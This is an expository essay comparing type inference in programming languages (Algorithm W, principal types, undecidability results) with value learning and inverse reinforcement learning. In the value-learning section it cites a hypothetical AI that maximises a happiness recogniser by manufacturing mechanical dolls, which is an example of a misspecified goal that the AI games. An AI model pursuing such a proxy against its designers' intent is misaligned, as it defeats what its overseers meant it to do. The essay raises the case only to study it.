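# What type inference teaches about inferring human intent from behaviour

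## Type inference and value learning explained

Type inference automatically works out the types in program code that does not state them. A checker reads the code, determines what kind of value each part must hold for the operations on it to make sense, and reports either the types or a conflict. Programmers have relied on it since the 1970s. Value learning, which is newer, tries to have an AI system learn what people want instead of having its designers specify it. Its best-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a goal that would explain a record of someone's behaviour.

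Type inference and value learning both start from something a person produced and infer something the person left unsaid. Researchers have spent half a century proving theorems about when type inference succeeds and what its results guarantee. It is much less clear how many of those lessons apply to inferring what people value.

### Types, checks and annotations

A type is a checkable description of which values an expression may take and which operations it supports. For example, the integer type covers whole numbers and supports subtraction. The string type covers text and supports joining, but in most programming languages subtracting one string from another is a type error.

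Languages also differ in when they check for such errors. Dynamically typed languages, such as Python, JavaScript and Erlang, check each operation immediately before it runs, so a faulty line causes an error only when the program reaches it. In statically typed languages, such as Java, a checker examines every branch of the program before it runs and rejects code it cannot verify. No checker can determine for every program whether it will fail, because that would require solving the halting problem, so static checkers reject some programs that would have run without errors.

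An annotation is a type or other constraint that the programmer states in the code. In Python, a programmer can write `def add1(x: int)` to record that `x` should be a whole number, and a separate tool can check every call to the function against it. A comment could record the same thing, but the tool would skip it.

### Inference on a two-line program

Here is a function with no annotations:

```
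def discount(price, rate):
    return price - price * rate
```

Suppose the language allows `-` and `*` only on numbers. Inference starts with a placeholder for each unknown type: *a* for `price`, *b* for `rate`, and *r* for the result. The multiplication makes sense only if *a* and *b* are both numbers, and it produces a number. The subtraction then has a number on each side and produces another, so *r* is a number too. The function therefore takes two numbers and returns a number, even though its author didn't declare any types.

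The basic method of type inference is older than programming languages. Henglein (2010), in *Notes on the history of type inference*, describes an algorithm that M. H. Newman published in 1943 for systems of formal logic. It gives every subexpression its own unknown, writes down the constraints that each function application and definition imposes, and substitutes equals for equals until nothing changes. It fails if the constraints are circular. Modern systems do much more, but the core is recognisable. The changelog for version 1.20 of Elixir, a dynamically typed language, gives an example in which a function adds `a` and `b` and passes the sum to a routine that accepts only integers. Addition alone would also allow decimals, but the checker infers that both inputs are integers from how the sum is used.

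The call `discount(100, 0.2)` returns 80, as it should, but `discount(100, 20)` returns −1900. Both calls are well typed. The author meant a rate between 0 and 1 and presumably did not want a negative price, but nothing in the code rules out the second call.

Someone who wants to "recover what is in" this function could mean any of three things. The first is what the code does, which is the complete relation between inputs and outputs, including the output −1900. The second is what the code can do without a runtime error, meaning the inputs on which it runs to the end. The third is what its author meant, which is a specification, a statement of what a program or agent should do that lets us judge whether its behaviour is correct. For `discount`, the specification would be that the rate lies between 0 and 1 and the result between zero and the full price.

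Type inference aims at the runtime-error target and only approximates it. In Python, for instance, the same function also works when `price` is a span of time, returning 80 minutes for 100 minutes less a fifth. An inference system that knows only about numbers would miss this harmless use. The guarantee that made the field's reputation also concerns runtime errors. Milner (1978) proved in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", where going wrong means something like adding an integer to a truth value. A program that returns −1900 can still meet that standard.

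A JavaScript example from *Polymorphic Type Inference for Dynamic Languages* (Castagna, Laurent and Nguyên, 2023) suggests that a more precise type need not be closer to what the programmer meant. JavaScript treats every value as either "truthy" or "falsy", and its "or" operator, `x || y`, returns `x` if `x` is truthy and `y` otherwise. From the code alone of an equivalent function, the paper's system infers a type that, according to the paper, "completely specifies the semantics of the function". For the function `x => x || 42`, it infers that a falsy input gives 42 and a truthy input gives a result of the same type. Programmers use this idiom to supply a default when a value is missing. But zero is falsy, so a caller who passes a legitimate 0 gets 42 back, which is a well-known trap. The inferred type describes almost completely what the code does, so it includes this bug rather than the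 behaviour the programmer intended.

### From combinatory logic to Elixir

Modern type inference begins with Hindley's *The Principal Type-Scheme of an Object in Combinatory Logic* (1969), a paper about a minimal formal system in which everything is a function. Hindley proved that every expression that has a type has a most general type, which a mechanical procedure can find. Haskell Curry proved the same result by another method at almost the same time. Milner's work extended the idea to a working programming language, ML, and gave an algorithm known as W, though he learned of Hindley's work only afterwards. By 1978 ML's type checker had been in use for nearly two years, and Milner reported that it caught a significant proportion of programming errors. He granted that one can argue convincingly for making programmers declare types, because declarations make programs easier to understand,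 and replied mainly that omitting them is convenient.

ML's design suited type inference, but languages such as Scheme were developed without it. Their programs freely use variables that hold a number at one moment and a list at the next, which simple equations between types cannot describe. In the 1990s, work on soft typing tried to infer types for such code anyway. Greenman (2017), in *Soft Typing*, sets out the requirements from Mike Fagan's dissertation on the subject: the checker must reject no syntactically correct program, must work without any declarations, and must insert a runtime check wherever it cannot show an operation to be safe. Andrew Wright built such a system for Scheme and tried it on 14 programs. It inferred types for all of them, as its design required, and often made them faster by showing that some runtime checks were unnecessary.

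Gradual typing, which dates from 2006, lets the programmer choose which code to annotate. Annotated code is checked statically, while unannotated code gets an explicit "unknown" type that is compatible with every other type. Runtime checks cover the places where the two kinds of code meet. Elixir v1.20, released in June 2026, combines type inference with gradual typing. It infers types for every Elixir program and checks it gradually, without type annotations. In the announcement, *Elixir v1.20 released*, Valim (2026) writes that type systems "cannot capture the intention of all of our programs with precision". Valim is referring to checkers that report errors in programs that work. The `discount` function has the opposite problem, because the checker accepts a call that plainly doesn't do what was intended.

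### Learning what people want

The case for value learning starts from the same gap between what someone wrote and what they meant. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) observes that a highly capable machine would act as programmed, which might fit its makers' intentions poorly. Soares discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces, voices and postures, then build a more intelligent one that maximises recognised happiness. The most efficient way to do that would be to manufacture vast numbers of mechanical dolls that set off the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard has since acknowledged. Soares attributes the failure to the goal itself, which the machine reads correctly but which contains no information about size or moral worth. Similarly, the inferred type of `discount` contains no information about the range of `rate`.

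Soares doubts that anyone could write in all the missing dimensions by hand, and suggests that a system could perhaps learn values from examples instead. Engineers already train systems this way to recognise cats in videos, because nobody can write down a rule for spotting one. For values, the examples usually come from what people do. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can show, so a system has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

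To make "what someone wants" precise enough to infer, researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. Take a shopkeeper deciding on discounts. There is a set of states (how much stock is left, how busy the shop is) and a set of actions (the discounts she might offer). A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken, and another distribution gives the chances of each starting state. A reward function, *R*, assigns a number to each step, and stands for what she wants. A discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; it has nothing to do with the discounts in the shop. Her policy, π, is her rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The policy's worth is the expected discounted reward:

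$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward that *R* assigns to her first step under the policy, $r_1$ is the reward for her second step, and so on without end. The formula multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay, adds up the results, and averages that sum over everything that might happen. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29.

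Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for acquiring skills from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

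The word "optimal" matters a great deal there, because an algorithm that sees only behaviour needs some assumption about how wants turn into actions. Even with such an assumption, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption the behavioural model; the assumed process is also called the planner. They find that most current work uses one of three planners. The first always takes a best action. The second, "Boltzmann-rational", takes every action with some probability but favours the better ones. The third maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour random, so it tends to avoid plans that a single slip would ruin. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with changes would be slightly faster if every connection held.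 An algorithm that assumes the first planner would infer a preference for direct trains, while one that assumes the third could explain the choice as caution about missed connections.

Suppose the shopkeeper types 20 into a till that expects 0.2, and the till pays out 1,900. If the algorithm assumes she plans optimally, it must find a reward function under which paying out 1,900 was at least as good as anything else she could have done. If it assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, it can treat the same payment as a slip.

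How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate note that a reward used to imitate someone need not match their true intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation, but the match is crucial when the aim is to understand the person's preferences. This is similar to the difference between recovering what `discount` does and recovering what its author meant, and the goal of value learning in the full sense is to recover what the person meant.

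### Setting the two side by side

Researchers in neither field seem to have compared the two at length. The pairs below are therefore hypotheses to test, and the right-hand column lists what would have to be true for each to hold.

| Type inference | Value learning | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Code, or a record of its runs | Human behaviour | Actions are evidence of aims in roughly the way that code is evidence of types |
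| Type | Reward function, or a constraint on behaviour | A statement of what is allowed can do some of the work of a statement of what is better |
| Interpreter (the software that executes the code) | Planner | Someone can describe the planner accurately enough to reason backwards through it |
| Annotation | Stated intent | People can say what they want, in a form that a system can check behaviour against |

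The comparison in the type row is imperfect because a type sorts values into acceptable and unacceptable, while a reward function ranks outcomes. A type is therefore closer to a constraint such as "never charge a negative price" than to a full account of what the shopkeeper wants.

The interpreter row holds only if the data are a program's runs. The interpreter then turns code into runs, as the planner turns reward into behaviour. If the data are the code itself, the programmer turns the intention into text, and may have misjudged the problem or mistyped. Milner could prove his theorem because he had an exact mathematical definition of what programs in his language do. Skalse and Abate think a complete account of the human planner would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

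## Principal types: one answer that covers all the others

Both inputs of `discount` had to be numbers because multiplication and subtraction require them. Many functions constrain their inputs far less. The identity function, which returns whatever it receives, works on integers, strings, lists of strings and so on, so it has infinitely many correct types. If an algorithm reported only one of them, such as integers in and integers out, nobody could use the function on a string. Hindley showed that, for a suitable language of types, there is a single type from which all the others follow.

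### Instances and generality

Programmers write the type of a function with an arrow, so `int → int` takes an integer and returns one. A function with two inputs gets two arrows, as in `int → int → bool`, which takes two integers and returns a truth value. Lower-case letters are type variables, which stand for types not yet determined. A type scheme puts ∀ ("for all") in front of some of its variables. The identity function has the scheme `∀a. a → a`, meaning that for every type *a* it takes an *a* and returns an *a*.

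You get an instance of a scheme by replacing its "for all" variables with types, using the same type wherever a variable recurs. So `int → int` is an instance of `∀a. a → a`, but `int → bool` isn't, because *a* would have to be both `int` and `bool`. One scheme is more general than another if the second is an instance of the first. A more general type is a stronger claim, since `∀a. a → a` implies `int → int` and every other instance, whereas a more general hypothesis in statistics is usually a weaker one.

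Damas and Milner (1982), in *Principal type-schemes for functional programs*, define a scheme as principal for an expression if the expression has that scheme and every other scheme the expression has is an instance of it. The first condition rules out schemes that are too general. For example, `∀a. ∀b. a → b` is more general than `∀a. a → a`, but the identity function doesn't have it, because it can't turn an integer into a string.

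### Working out the type of `twice`

Here is a function that applies another function two times:

```
twice f x = f (f x)
```

Inference begins by giving each parameter a fresh variable, *p* for `f` and *q* for `x`. The inner call `f x` makes sense only if `f` is a function that accepts a *q*. Its result needs another fresh variable, *r*. The outer call passes that *r* back into `f` and produces something new, *s*. Each call therefore contributes an equation:

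```
p = q → r      from the inner call, f x
p = r → s      from the outer call, f (f x)
```

Solving such equations is called unification, and the standard algorithm is Robinson's, from 1965. Both equations describe *p*, so `q → r` must equal `r → s`. Two function types are equal only if their inputs match and their outputs match, which gives *q* = *r* and *r* = *s*. All three variables are therefore the same type, and *p* is `s → s`. The whole function takes a *p* and a *q* and returns an *s*, so its type is `(s → s) → s → s`. Nothing outside the definition restricts *s*, so the last step, generalisation, puts "for all" in front of it. With the variable renamed, the result is

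```
twice : ∀a. (a → a) → a → a
```

`twice` passes the output of `f` back to `f` as input, so `f` must return the same type it accepts, but that type can be anything.

The equations have other solutions, such as setting every variable to `int`. Robinson's algorithm is useful because it guarantees that its solution includes only what the equations require. If two types can be made equal at all, any other way of making them equal is the algorithm's solution followed by further replacements. For example, replacing *s* with `int` in the solution above gives the all-integer solution.

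Unification can fail because of either a clash, such as `int = bool`, or a circular equation. For example, a function that applies its argument to itself, `f f`, requires the type `p` of `f` to satisfy `p = p → r`, which no finite type does.

Algorithm W, from Milner's 1978 paper, interleaves these steps as it walks through the program. It has only four cases:

- For a name that is already in scope, W looks up the scheme and replaces its "for all" variables with fresh ones.
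- For a call, it infers types for the function and the argument, then unifies the function's type with "argument type → fresh variable".
- For a function definition, it gives the parameter a fresh variable and infers the body.
- For `let x = e1 in e2`, which names the value of one expression for use in another, it infers `e1`, generalises the result, and then infers `e2`.

At `let`, W may put "for all" only in front of type variables that don't occur in the types of the surrounding names. Suppose a programmer writes the identity function as `fun x -> (let y = x in y)`. Here `y` has the same type as `x`. If W generalised the variable in that type, `y` would count as a value of every type. Laurent and Vitek (2025), in *Type inference for functional and imperative dynamic languages*, explain that the checker could then infer that the function returns a value of the empty type. No such value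 exists, so the type would describe a function that never returns, but this function returns immediately.

### Why the algorithm never has to guess

Milner showed in 1978 that W's answers are safe, but not that they are the most general ones available. Damas and Milner later proved, for the purely functional part of ML, that if an expression has any type under the given assumptions, W succeeds and computes a principal, or most general, type scheme for it. W can therefore always determine whether a program is typable, because it fails only when no type exists.

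The theorem matters because the rules of the type system seem to require guesswork, a difficulty Leijen and Ye (2025) describe in *Principal Type Inference under a Prefix*. The rule for functions allows the parameter to have any type that makes the rest of the derivation work, but doesn't specify how to find one. An algorithm that followed the rule literally might try `int`, reach a contradiction forty lines later, then go back and try `bool`. W instead gives the parameter a fresh type variable and fills it in by solving equations. Every valid type is an instance of the resulting type, so choosing it rules out no valid use.

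O'Brien, Rémy and Scherer (2025), in *Omnidirectional type inference for ML*, describe some practical consequences. Each local decision is already the best one, so the algorithm needn't backtrack. Harmless edits, such as reordering a function's arguments or replacing a name with its definition, don't change whether a program passes. A checker can infer the type of `twice` once, store it, and rely on it in files written later. None of this depends on what the author had in mind. Even if someone wrote `twice` purely for integers, its principal type lets others use it with other types.

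### What the guarantee costs

These two programs do the same thing:

```
let id = (fun x -> x) in (id 3, id true)

(fun id -> (id 3, id true)) (fun x -> x)
```

Each produces the pair `(3, true)`, but W accepts the first and rejects the second. In the first, `let` gives `id` the scheme `∀a. a → a`, and W makes a fresh copy of it for each use, so one copy can become `int → int` and the other `bool → bool`. In the second, `id` is a parameter and has a single type variable, *p*. The call `id 3` requires *p* = `int → q`, and `id true` requires *p* = `bool → r`, so unification fails because it would need `int = bool`.

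It is tempting to fix this by letting parameters have "for all" types too. But then the function `fun id -> (id 3, id true)` has at least two reasonable types:

```
(∀a. a → a)      → (int, bool)
(∀a. a → string) → (string, string)
```

The first suits a caller who passes in the identity function. The second suits a caller who passes in a routine that prints any value as text. Neither is an instance of the other, and nothing in the code favours either. O'Brien and colleagues show the same problem with objects in OCaml, a descendant of ML. In such cases, they have the programmer annotate the parameter with the intended type. Types of this kind can also make type inference undecidable, which is a separate problem. Damas and Milner's system avoids the choice by excluding both types from its language, so it rejects a program that would run without error.

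Some additions to ML preserve principal types. O'Brien and colleagues call these features "robust" and count certain kinds of extensible record among them. They call features that break principal types "fragile", and one of these is among the most common features in everyday programming.

### When one symbol has two meanings

In Python and JavaScript, `+` adds numbers and joins strings. Consider

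```
add x y = x + y
```

This function has the type `num → num → num` and also the type `str → str → str`. The obvious scheme with both as instances, `∀a. a → a → a`, is wrong because it means that `add` accepts two values of any type and returns a third of the same type. Adding two functions is an error in Python and produces a string in JavaScript. In the basic system, then, `add` has at least two correct types, neither more general than the other, and no valid type has both as instances. Whichever type the checker picks, it will reject some valid calls.

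Real languages handle such cases differently. Leijen and Ye consider a name `f` that has one definition for integers and another for truth values. They resolve `f 1` to the integer version because the argument is an integer, and reject `fun x -> f x` because nothing determines which version is meant. OCaml instead chooses a type in some ambiguous cases. Suppose a program defines a `point` record with fields `x` and `y`, and then a `gray_point` record with fields `x`, `y` and `color`. A function that reads `r.x` could accept either type of record. OCaml gives a warning and assumes the type defined later, so swapping the two definitions can change the inferred type of a function that mentions neither by name.

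The default can also cause errors later in the code. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, a function reads `r.x` and then reads `y` from the same `r`, this time annotated as a `point`. OCaml rejects the function because it has already given `r` the type `gray_point`. Their system, OmniML, postpones the choice of type when it meets `r.x`, works through other constraints, and returns to the choice once the annotation has determined the type. If nothing determines it, OmniML reports the ambiguity as an error. The result is principal again, and OmniML accepts programs that OCaml's current checker rejects.

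Two better-known repairs extend the language of types so that it can express what `add` does. One is Haskell's type classes, which add conditions to "for all". The type of `add` becomes `∀a. Addable a ⇒ a → a → a`, which means "for every type *a* that has an addition". This type covers numbers and strings but excludes functions, so `add` has a principal type again. At run time the program passes `add` a hidden table containing the right addition for the type being used, so one compiled function handles both numbers and strings. The drawback is that inference can find this type only if a person has already defined addable types as a class and listed its members.

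Intersection types, which Coppo and Dezani pioneered, let a value have several types at once. With ∧ for "and also", `add` gets

```
(num → num → num) ∧ (str → str → str)
```

Intersection types also allow the rejected program with `id` as a parameter, because `id` can have the type `(int → int) ∧ (bool → bool)`. Some of these systems keep a form of principality, but with a more complicated meaning of "instance". Pautasso and Ronchi Della Rocca (2026) explain why in *Principal Typing for Intersection Types, Forty-Five Years Later*. With simple types, every derivation for a given program has the same tree shape and only the types at the nodes differ, so replacing type variables in the principal derivation is enough to produce the others. With intersections the shape varies too, because one derivation may type the argument `fun x -> x` once and another may type it twice, for integers and for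 truth values. A second operation, called expansion, adds the extra copies. Replacement and expansion together produce every typing of the program from the principal one, but in these systems it is usually impossible to decide whether a program has a type at all.

### A precise type for JavaScript's "or"

The system of Castagna and colleagues, which produced the type for `x || 42`, combines "for all" with intersections, and with union types, whose values belong to at least one of several types. Their opening example is JavaScript's "or" operator written as a function:

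```
function lOr (x, y) {
  if (x) { return x; } else { return y; }
}
```

A first attempt at a type might be `(Bool, Bool) → Bool`, which excludes most of the ways people use the operator. Since JavaScript accepts any pair of arguments, a second attempt might be `(Any, Any) → Any`, which is true and nearly useless. To do better, the system uses the types `Falsy`, the union of JavaScript's eight falsy values, and `Truthy`, which covers everything else. The inferred type is

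```
∀a, b. ((a ∧ Truthy, Any) → a ∧ Truthy) ∧ ((Falsy, b) → b)
```

The first half covers a truthy first argument, which is returned with its own type whatever the second argument is. The second half covers a falsy first argument, where the result has the type of the second. A caller who passes in an object therefore knows the result will be an object of the same type, whereas a cruder type would guarantee only that the result is truthy.

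The algorithm infers this intersection by narrowing, or giving a variable a more specific type inside each branch of a test. It starts with a fresh type variable for `x`, as W would. At `if (x)`, it splits the type of `x` into the part inside `Truthy` and the part outside. It types the first branch using the part inside and the second using the part outside, and the two results become the two halves of the intersection.

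JavaScript's official specification makes inference harder because it tests the result of a function call, `ToBoolean(x)`, instead of `x` itself. The algorithm has to work backwards from the result to `x`. `ToBoolean` has the type `(Truthy → true) ∧ (Falsy → false)`, so a result of `true` can only have come from a truthy argument. This lets the algorithm split `x` into truthy and falsy cases and infer the same type for `lOr` as before.

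The precision carries over to code that uses the function. For `lOr(x, x)`, which always returns `x`, the system infers `∀a. a → a`. It types the call once for truthy `x` and once for falsy `x`, then joins the two results, which together make up all of *a*.

The system keeps "for all" types, even though intersections are more expressive, because a library author can't list every use of a function in advance. Inside a finished program that applies the identity function to an integer and a truth value, `(int → int) ∧ (bool → bool)` is enough. But without a "for all" type, the checker would have to re-examine a library function whenever someone applied it to a new kind of argument. Castagna and colleagues therefore generalise only at the top level of a program, where definitions become available to other code, and use intersections for everything local.

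### What the precision costs

This system is precise, but it has no principal types. Castagna and colleagues give the example of `map`, which applies a function to every element of a list. Their algorithm infers, roughly, that `map` turns a function from *a* to *b* into a function from lists of *a* to lists of *b*. But for each length *n*, the rules also allow a proof that `map` turns lists of length *n* into lists of length *n*. These types are all correct, but none follows from the inferred one, and no finite type in the system expresses them all. The algorithm infers a good type and misses the others, although it can check any one of them if the programmer writes it down.

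Laurent and Vitek, who extend the approach to programs that modify their data, give a smaller example. Suppose `f` can return anything, and a program stores the result of `f 42` in `x` and builds the pair `(x, x)`. Both halves are the same value, so either both are integers or neither is. Likewise, either both are truth values or neither is. Any finite list of such distinctions can be extended to give a more precise type.

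The search also takes more computation. Unification returns one best solution, but once one type can count as part of another, the algorithm has to solve inequalities, and the best solution is a finite set of alternatives. The algorithm tries each alternative, backtracking between them. An early version of the prototype took about 40 seconds to infer the type of a single tree-rebalancing function from OCaml's standard library. Caching repeated work cut that to 4 seconds, which Castagna and colleagues still consider far too slow for real applications.

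Other researchers have made the opposite choice and kept principal types. Subtyping, which lets a value of a narrower type be used where a broader one is expected, had long been awkward to combine with inference. Dolan and Mycroft combined them in 2017 in a small language called MLsub, which has compact principal types, by strictly separating the types that describe inputs from those that describe outputs. The method was simpler than it looked, and Parreaux's *The Simple Essence of Algebraic Subtyping* gives an alternative algorithm in under 500 lines of code. *MLstruct* (2022) then added union and intersection types while keeping principal inference.

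A principal type can still take a long time to compute. *The Simple Essence of Boolean-Algebraic Subtyping* (2026) examines the rules behind MLstruct and proves that deciding whether one type is a subtype of another is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every input. MLstruct's inference avoids backtracking but gives up overloading. As Castagna and colleagues point out, MLsub and MLstruct don't allow intersections of function types, so the type of `lOr` given above can't be written in either. They say that both "trade expressivity for principality", and defend their own choice to keep overloading by arguing that it is too common in languages such as JavaScript and Erlang to leave out.

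### Who supplies the single answer

The same code for `add` has a principal type in Haskell but not in Damas and Milner's system. Whether a single best answer exists depends on the program, which types the designers allowed, and what they counted as an instance. Damas and Milner got their theorem by not allowing parameters to have "for all" types, and MLsub and MLstruct got theirs by leaving out intersections of function types. Castagna and colleagues kept those intersections and lost the guarantee.

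Value learning has no such settled language. To prove that behaviour has one best explanation, someone would first have to decide which reward functions count as candidates and what it means for one to be an instance of another. Even then, it is unclear whether any sensible choice would yield a "principal reward". Restricting the candidates would also cause more trouble than it does in type inference, because the error could go unnoticed. When a program falls outside Damas and Milner's language, W fails and the programmer finds out, but an algorithm that fits rewards to behaviour will typically return the best candidate it has, even if what the person wants isn't among them.

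## Decidability: what an algorithm can infer without annotations

Algorithm W always stops and returns either a principal type or a report that none exists. Many useful extensions of Damas and Milner's language have no algorithm that always does this, including one in which every typable program still has a principal type. A best answer can therefore exist even when no algorithm can reliably determine whether there is one.

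A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the correct answer for every program. Some undecidable questions still have a semi-algorithm, which halts whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when it is no. While it is still running, an observer can't tell whether the answer is no or the semi-algorithm just needs more time to reach a yes.

Wells (1999), in *Typability and type checking in System F are equivalent and undecidable*, distinguishes the question of whether a program has any type (typability) from the question of whether it has a particular supplied type (type checking). In ML, one algorithm answers both, because it can infer the principal type and check whether the supplied type is an instance of it. In richer languages, checking is often much easier than inferring, though not always.

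### Decidable but exponentially slow

For years, many programmers believed that ML type inference takes at most polynomial time. These definitions show what can go wrong:

```
d0 x = (x, x)
d1 x = d0 (d0 x)
d2 x = d1 (d1 x)
d3 x = d2 (d2 x)
```

The function `d0` has the type `∀a. a → (a, a)`. In `d1`, the inner copy of `d0` takes an *a* and returns `(a, a)`, and the outer copy turns that pair into `((a, a), (a, a))`, so the result type has four leaves. `d2` multiplies the number of leaves by four twice, which gives 16. Each new line squares the previous count, so the result type of d*n* has $2^{2^n}$ leaves. `d4` therefore has 65,536 leaves, and `d5`, the sixth short line of code, has 4,294,967,296.

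Mairson (1990), in *Deciding ML Typability is Complete for Deterministic Exponential Time*, tried a version of this example up to `d4`. The computation used over two minutes of processor time and 60 megabytes of memory on a workstation of the day, and had printed 173 pages of the type when Mairson stopped it. In a footnote, Mairson asks of such cases, "does it really make any difference if the type system is decidable?"

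Most of those pages are repetition. Both halves of each pair have the same type, so a checker that stores each repeated piece once needs only 32 pairs to represent the result type of `d5`. But that number doubles with every line, so `d30` would need over a billion.

A cleverer representation can't remove the problem entirely. Mairson proved that merely deciding whether an ML program has a type is DEXPTIME-complete, which means that it can take exponential time and is as hard as any other problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The proof turns any Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) that runs for exponentially many steps into a short ML program that has a type exactly when the machine accepts its input. As in `d5`, a few lines of repeated composition apply a function exponentially many times. Here the function encodes one step of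 the machine, so type inference has to carry out the whole computation. Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn proved the same bound at about the same time by a different method.

The worst case hardly matters in practice. Kanellakis, Mairson and Mitchell (1990) note in *Unification and ML Type Reconstruction* that, despite their worst-case bounds, the usual algorithms have not been found to slow compilation substantially. Limiting how deeply `let` definitions nest is enough to guarantee polynomial time, though Mairson found the restriction arbitrary. An average-case analysis might explain the good performance better, but Mairson doubted that anyone could choose a convincing probability distribution over programs.

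### When a function calls itself at a different type

The next extension of ML makes inference undecidable. Here is a Haskell program that needs it, where `::` means "has the type":

```
data Nested a = End | Cons a (Nested [a])

size :: Nested a -> Int
size End           = 0
size (Cons x rest) = 1 + size rest
```

The first line defines a container in which each element is nested one list deeper than the element before it. For example, `Cons 1 (Cons [2, 3] (Cons [[4], [5, 6]] End))` has size 3.

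If the programmer deletes the signature, the line that starts `size ::`, Haskell rejects the program. Without a signature, a function has only one type inside its own definition and becomes general afterwards. The argument of `size` is a `Nested a` and `rest` is a `Nested [a]`, so the recursive call requires *a* = `[a]`, which is circular. With the signature, the checker starts by assuming that `size` has type `∀a. Nested a → Int`. For the recursive call, it replaces *a* with `[a]` in a fresh copy of that type, then confirms that the body returns an integer, so it doesn't need to search for a type.

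In 1984, Alan Mycroft proposed letting a function be used at different types inside its own definition, now called polymorphic recursion. This makes inference circular, since typing the body requires the function's type scheme, and finding the scheme requires typing the body. One procedure starts with the most general guess, `∀a. a`, types the body, and uses the result as the next guess until the guess stops changing. For `size`, the first round gives `∀a. Nested a → Int` and the second gives it again, so the procedure stops.

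Emms and Leiß (1997) explain in *Extending the Type Checker of SML by Polymorphic Recursion* that Mycroft's system keeps both principal types and the guarantee against runtime type errors. Mycroft's procedure finds the principal type of any typable program but runs forever on every untypable one. Later procedures halted on every known example of an untypable program, which left open whether one of them always halts.

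The answer came from a problem called semi-unification, to which Henglein (1989) and others had linked polymorphic recursion. Unification makes the two sides of each equation equal, whereas semi-unification requires only that the right side become an instance of the left. Formally, given pairs of types $(\sigma_i, \tau_i)$, it asks whether there is a replacement of variables, $\varphi$, such that, for each pair, some further replacement $\psi_i$ satisfies

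$$\psi_i(\varphi(\sigma_i)) = \varphi(\tau_i)$$

The recursive call in `size` can be simplified to the pair (*a*, `[a]`). Unification fails because the equation is circular. Semi-unification succeeds, with $\varphi$ changing nothing and $\psi$ replacing *a* with `[a]`. In *Constructive Many-one Reduction from the Halting Problem to Semi-unification*, Dudenhefner (2022) describes $\varphi$ as recording what holds throughout the code and each $\psi$ as adding the local conditions of one call.

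Henglein and, separately, Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn showed that an algorithm for either problem would give an algorithm for the other. Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn then proved semi-unification undecidable in 1990, two years after wrongly claiming it was decidable. Their proof was intricate and relied on an older construction that nobody had published in full. Dudenhefner has since given a more direct proof and checked every step with the proof assistant Coq.

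The boundary between decidable and undecidable inference is surprisingly close to simple programs. Semi-unification is decidable with one inequality, which covers functions like `size` that call themselves only once, but undecidable with two.

Emms and Leiß thought polymorphic recursion was worth having anyway. They added it to a widely used ML compiler, saw no significant slowdown in limited use, and pointed out that a programmer would stop a checker that ran for too long. Discussing a different language, Wells makes the good objection that compilers relying on this sort of solution would give up at arbitrary points, so a program might pass under one compiler and fail under another. Haskell instead requires a type signature for polymorphic recursion.

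### "For all" types everywhere

The program `fun id -> (id 3, id true)` has no type in ML because a parameter can't have a "for all" type. System F, which Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds invented independently in the 1970s, allows such types anywhere, so one general function can be an argument to another. Daniel Leivant raised the question of inferring types for unannotated System F programs in 1983, and Milner later called its decidability one of the field's "embarrassing open problems". Wells proved that typability and type checking are both undecidable.

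The result about checking is more surprising, because a single signature was enough in the `size` example. In System F, a type for the whole program still leaves the types of its inner functions unknown. Wells first showed that an algorithm for checking would also solve semi-unification. Wells then extended the result to typability by constructing programs whose structure forces particular variables to have particular types. This reduces the question of whether a program has a given type to the question of whether a program has any type at all.

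Wells reports a proof by Aleksy Schubert that typability remains undecidable even when every function parameter is annotated, because the annotations still don't mark where a general value becomes a specific one. If the programmer marks those steps too, a checker only has to compare types, but the code is tedious to write. To take the first half of a pair containing an integer and a string, for example, the programmer would have to pass both types to the function along with the pair. *Implicit Polarized F* (2022) notes that practical languages have historically avoided full System F because inference for it is undecidable.

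The trouble starts at a precise point, which depends on the "rank" of the types allowed. Rank counts how deeply "for all" may appear to the left of arrows:

```
rank 1:   ∀a. a → a
rank 2:   (∀a. a → a) → (int, bool)
rank 3:   ((∀a. a → a) → int) → int
```

*Type reconstruction in finite-rank fragments of the polymorphic λ-calculus* (Kfoury and Tiuryn, 1990) proved that inference at rank 2 is about as hard as for ML, so it is decidable. It also proved that inference is undecidable at every higher rank if the language includes certain built-in constants. *A Direct Algorithm for Type Inference in the Rank 2 Fragment* (Kfoury and Wells, 1993) proved undecidability at those ranks without the constants and gave a more practical algorithm for rank 2.

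A decidable inference algorithm can still produce useless types. Lushman points out in *Direct and Expressive Type Inference for the Rank 2 Fragment of System F* that a rank-2 algorithm must either get help from the user or choose arbitrarily among a program's types. Without help, the Kfoury–Wells algorithm produces types of no practical use. For example, in `fun id -> (id 3, id true)`, an algorithm could give `id` the type `∀a. a`, which makes both calls legal because a value of that type could be anything. But no working function has that type, so there would be no working function to pass in as `id`.

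### Adding types to dynamically typed code

In gradual typing, every program already has a type if the checker may fill the gaps with "unknown", so the aim is to replace the unknowns with more informative types. Migeed and Palsberg (2020), in *What is Decidable about Gradual Types*, study the set of all such improvements to a program. They give algorithms that decide whether the set is finite, whether it contains only the original program, and whether it has a single most precise member. Deciding whether the set has a maximal member, one that no further annotation can improve, is NP-hard.

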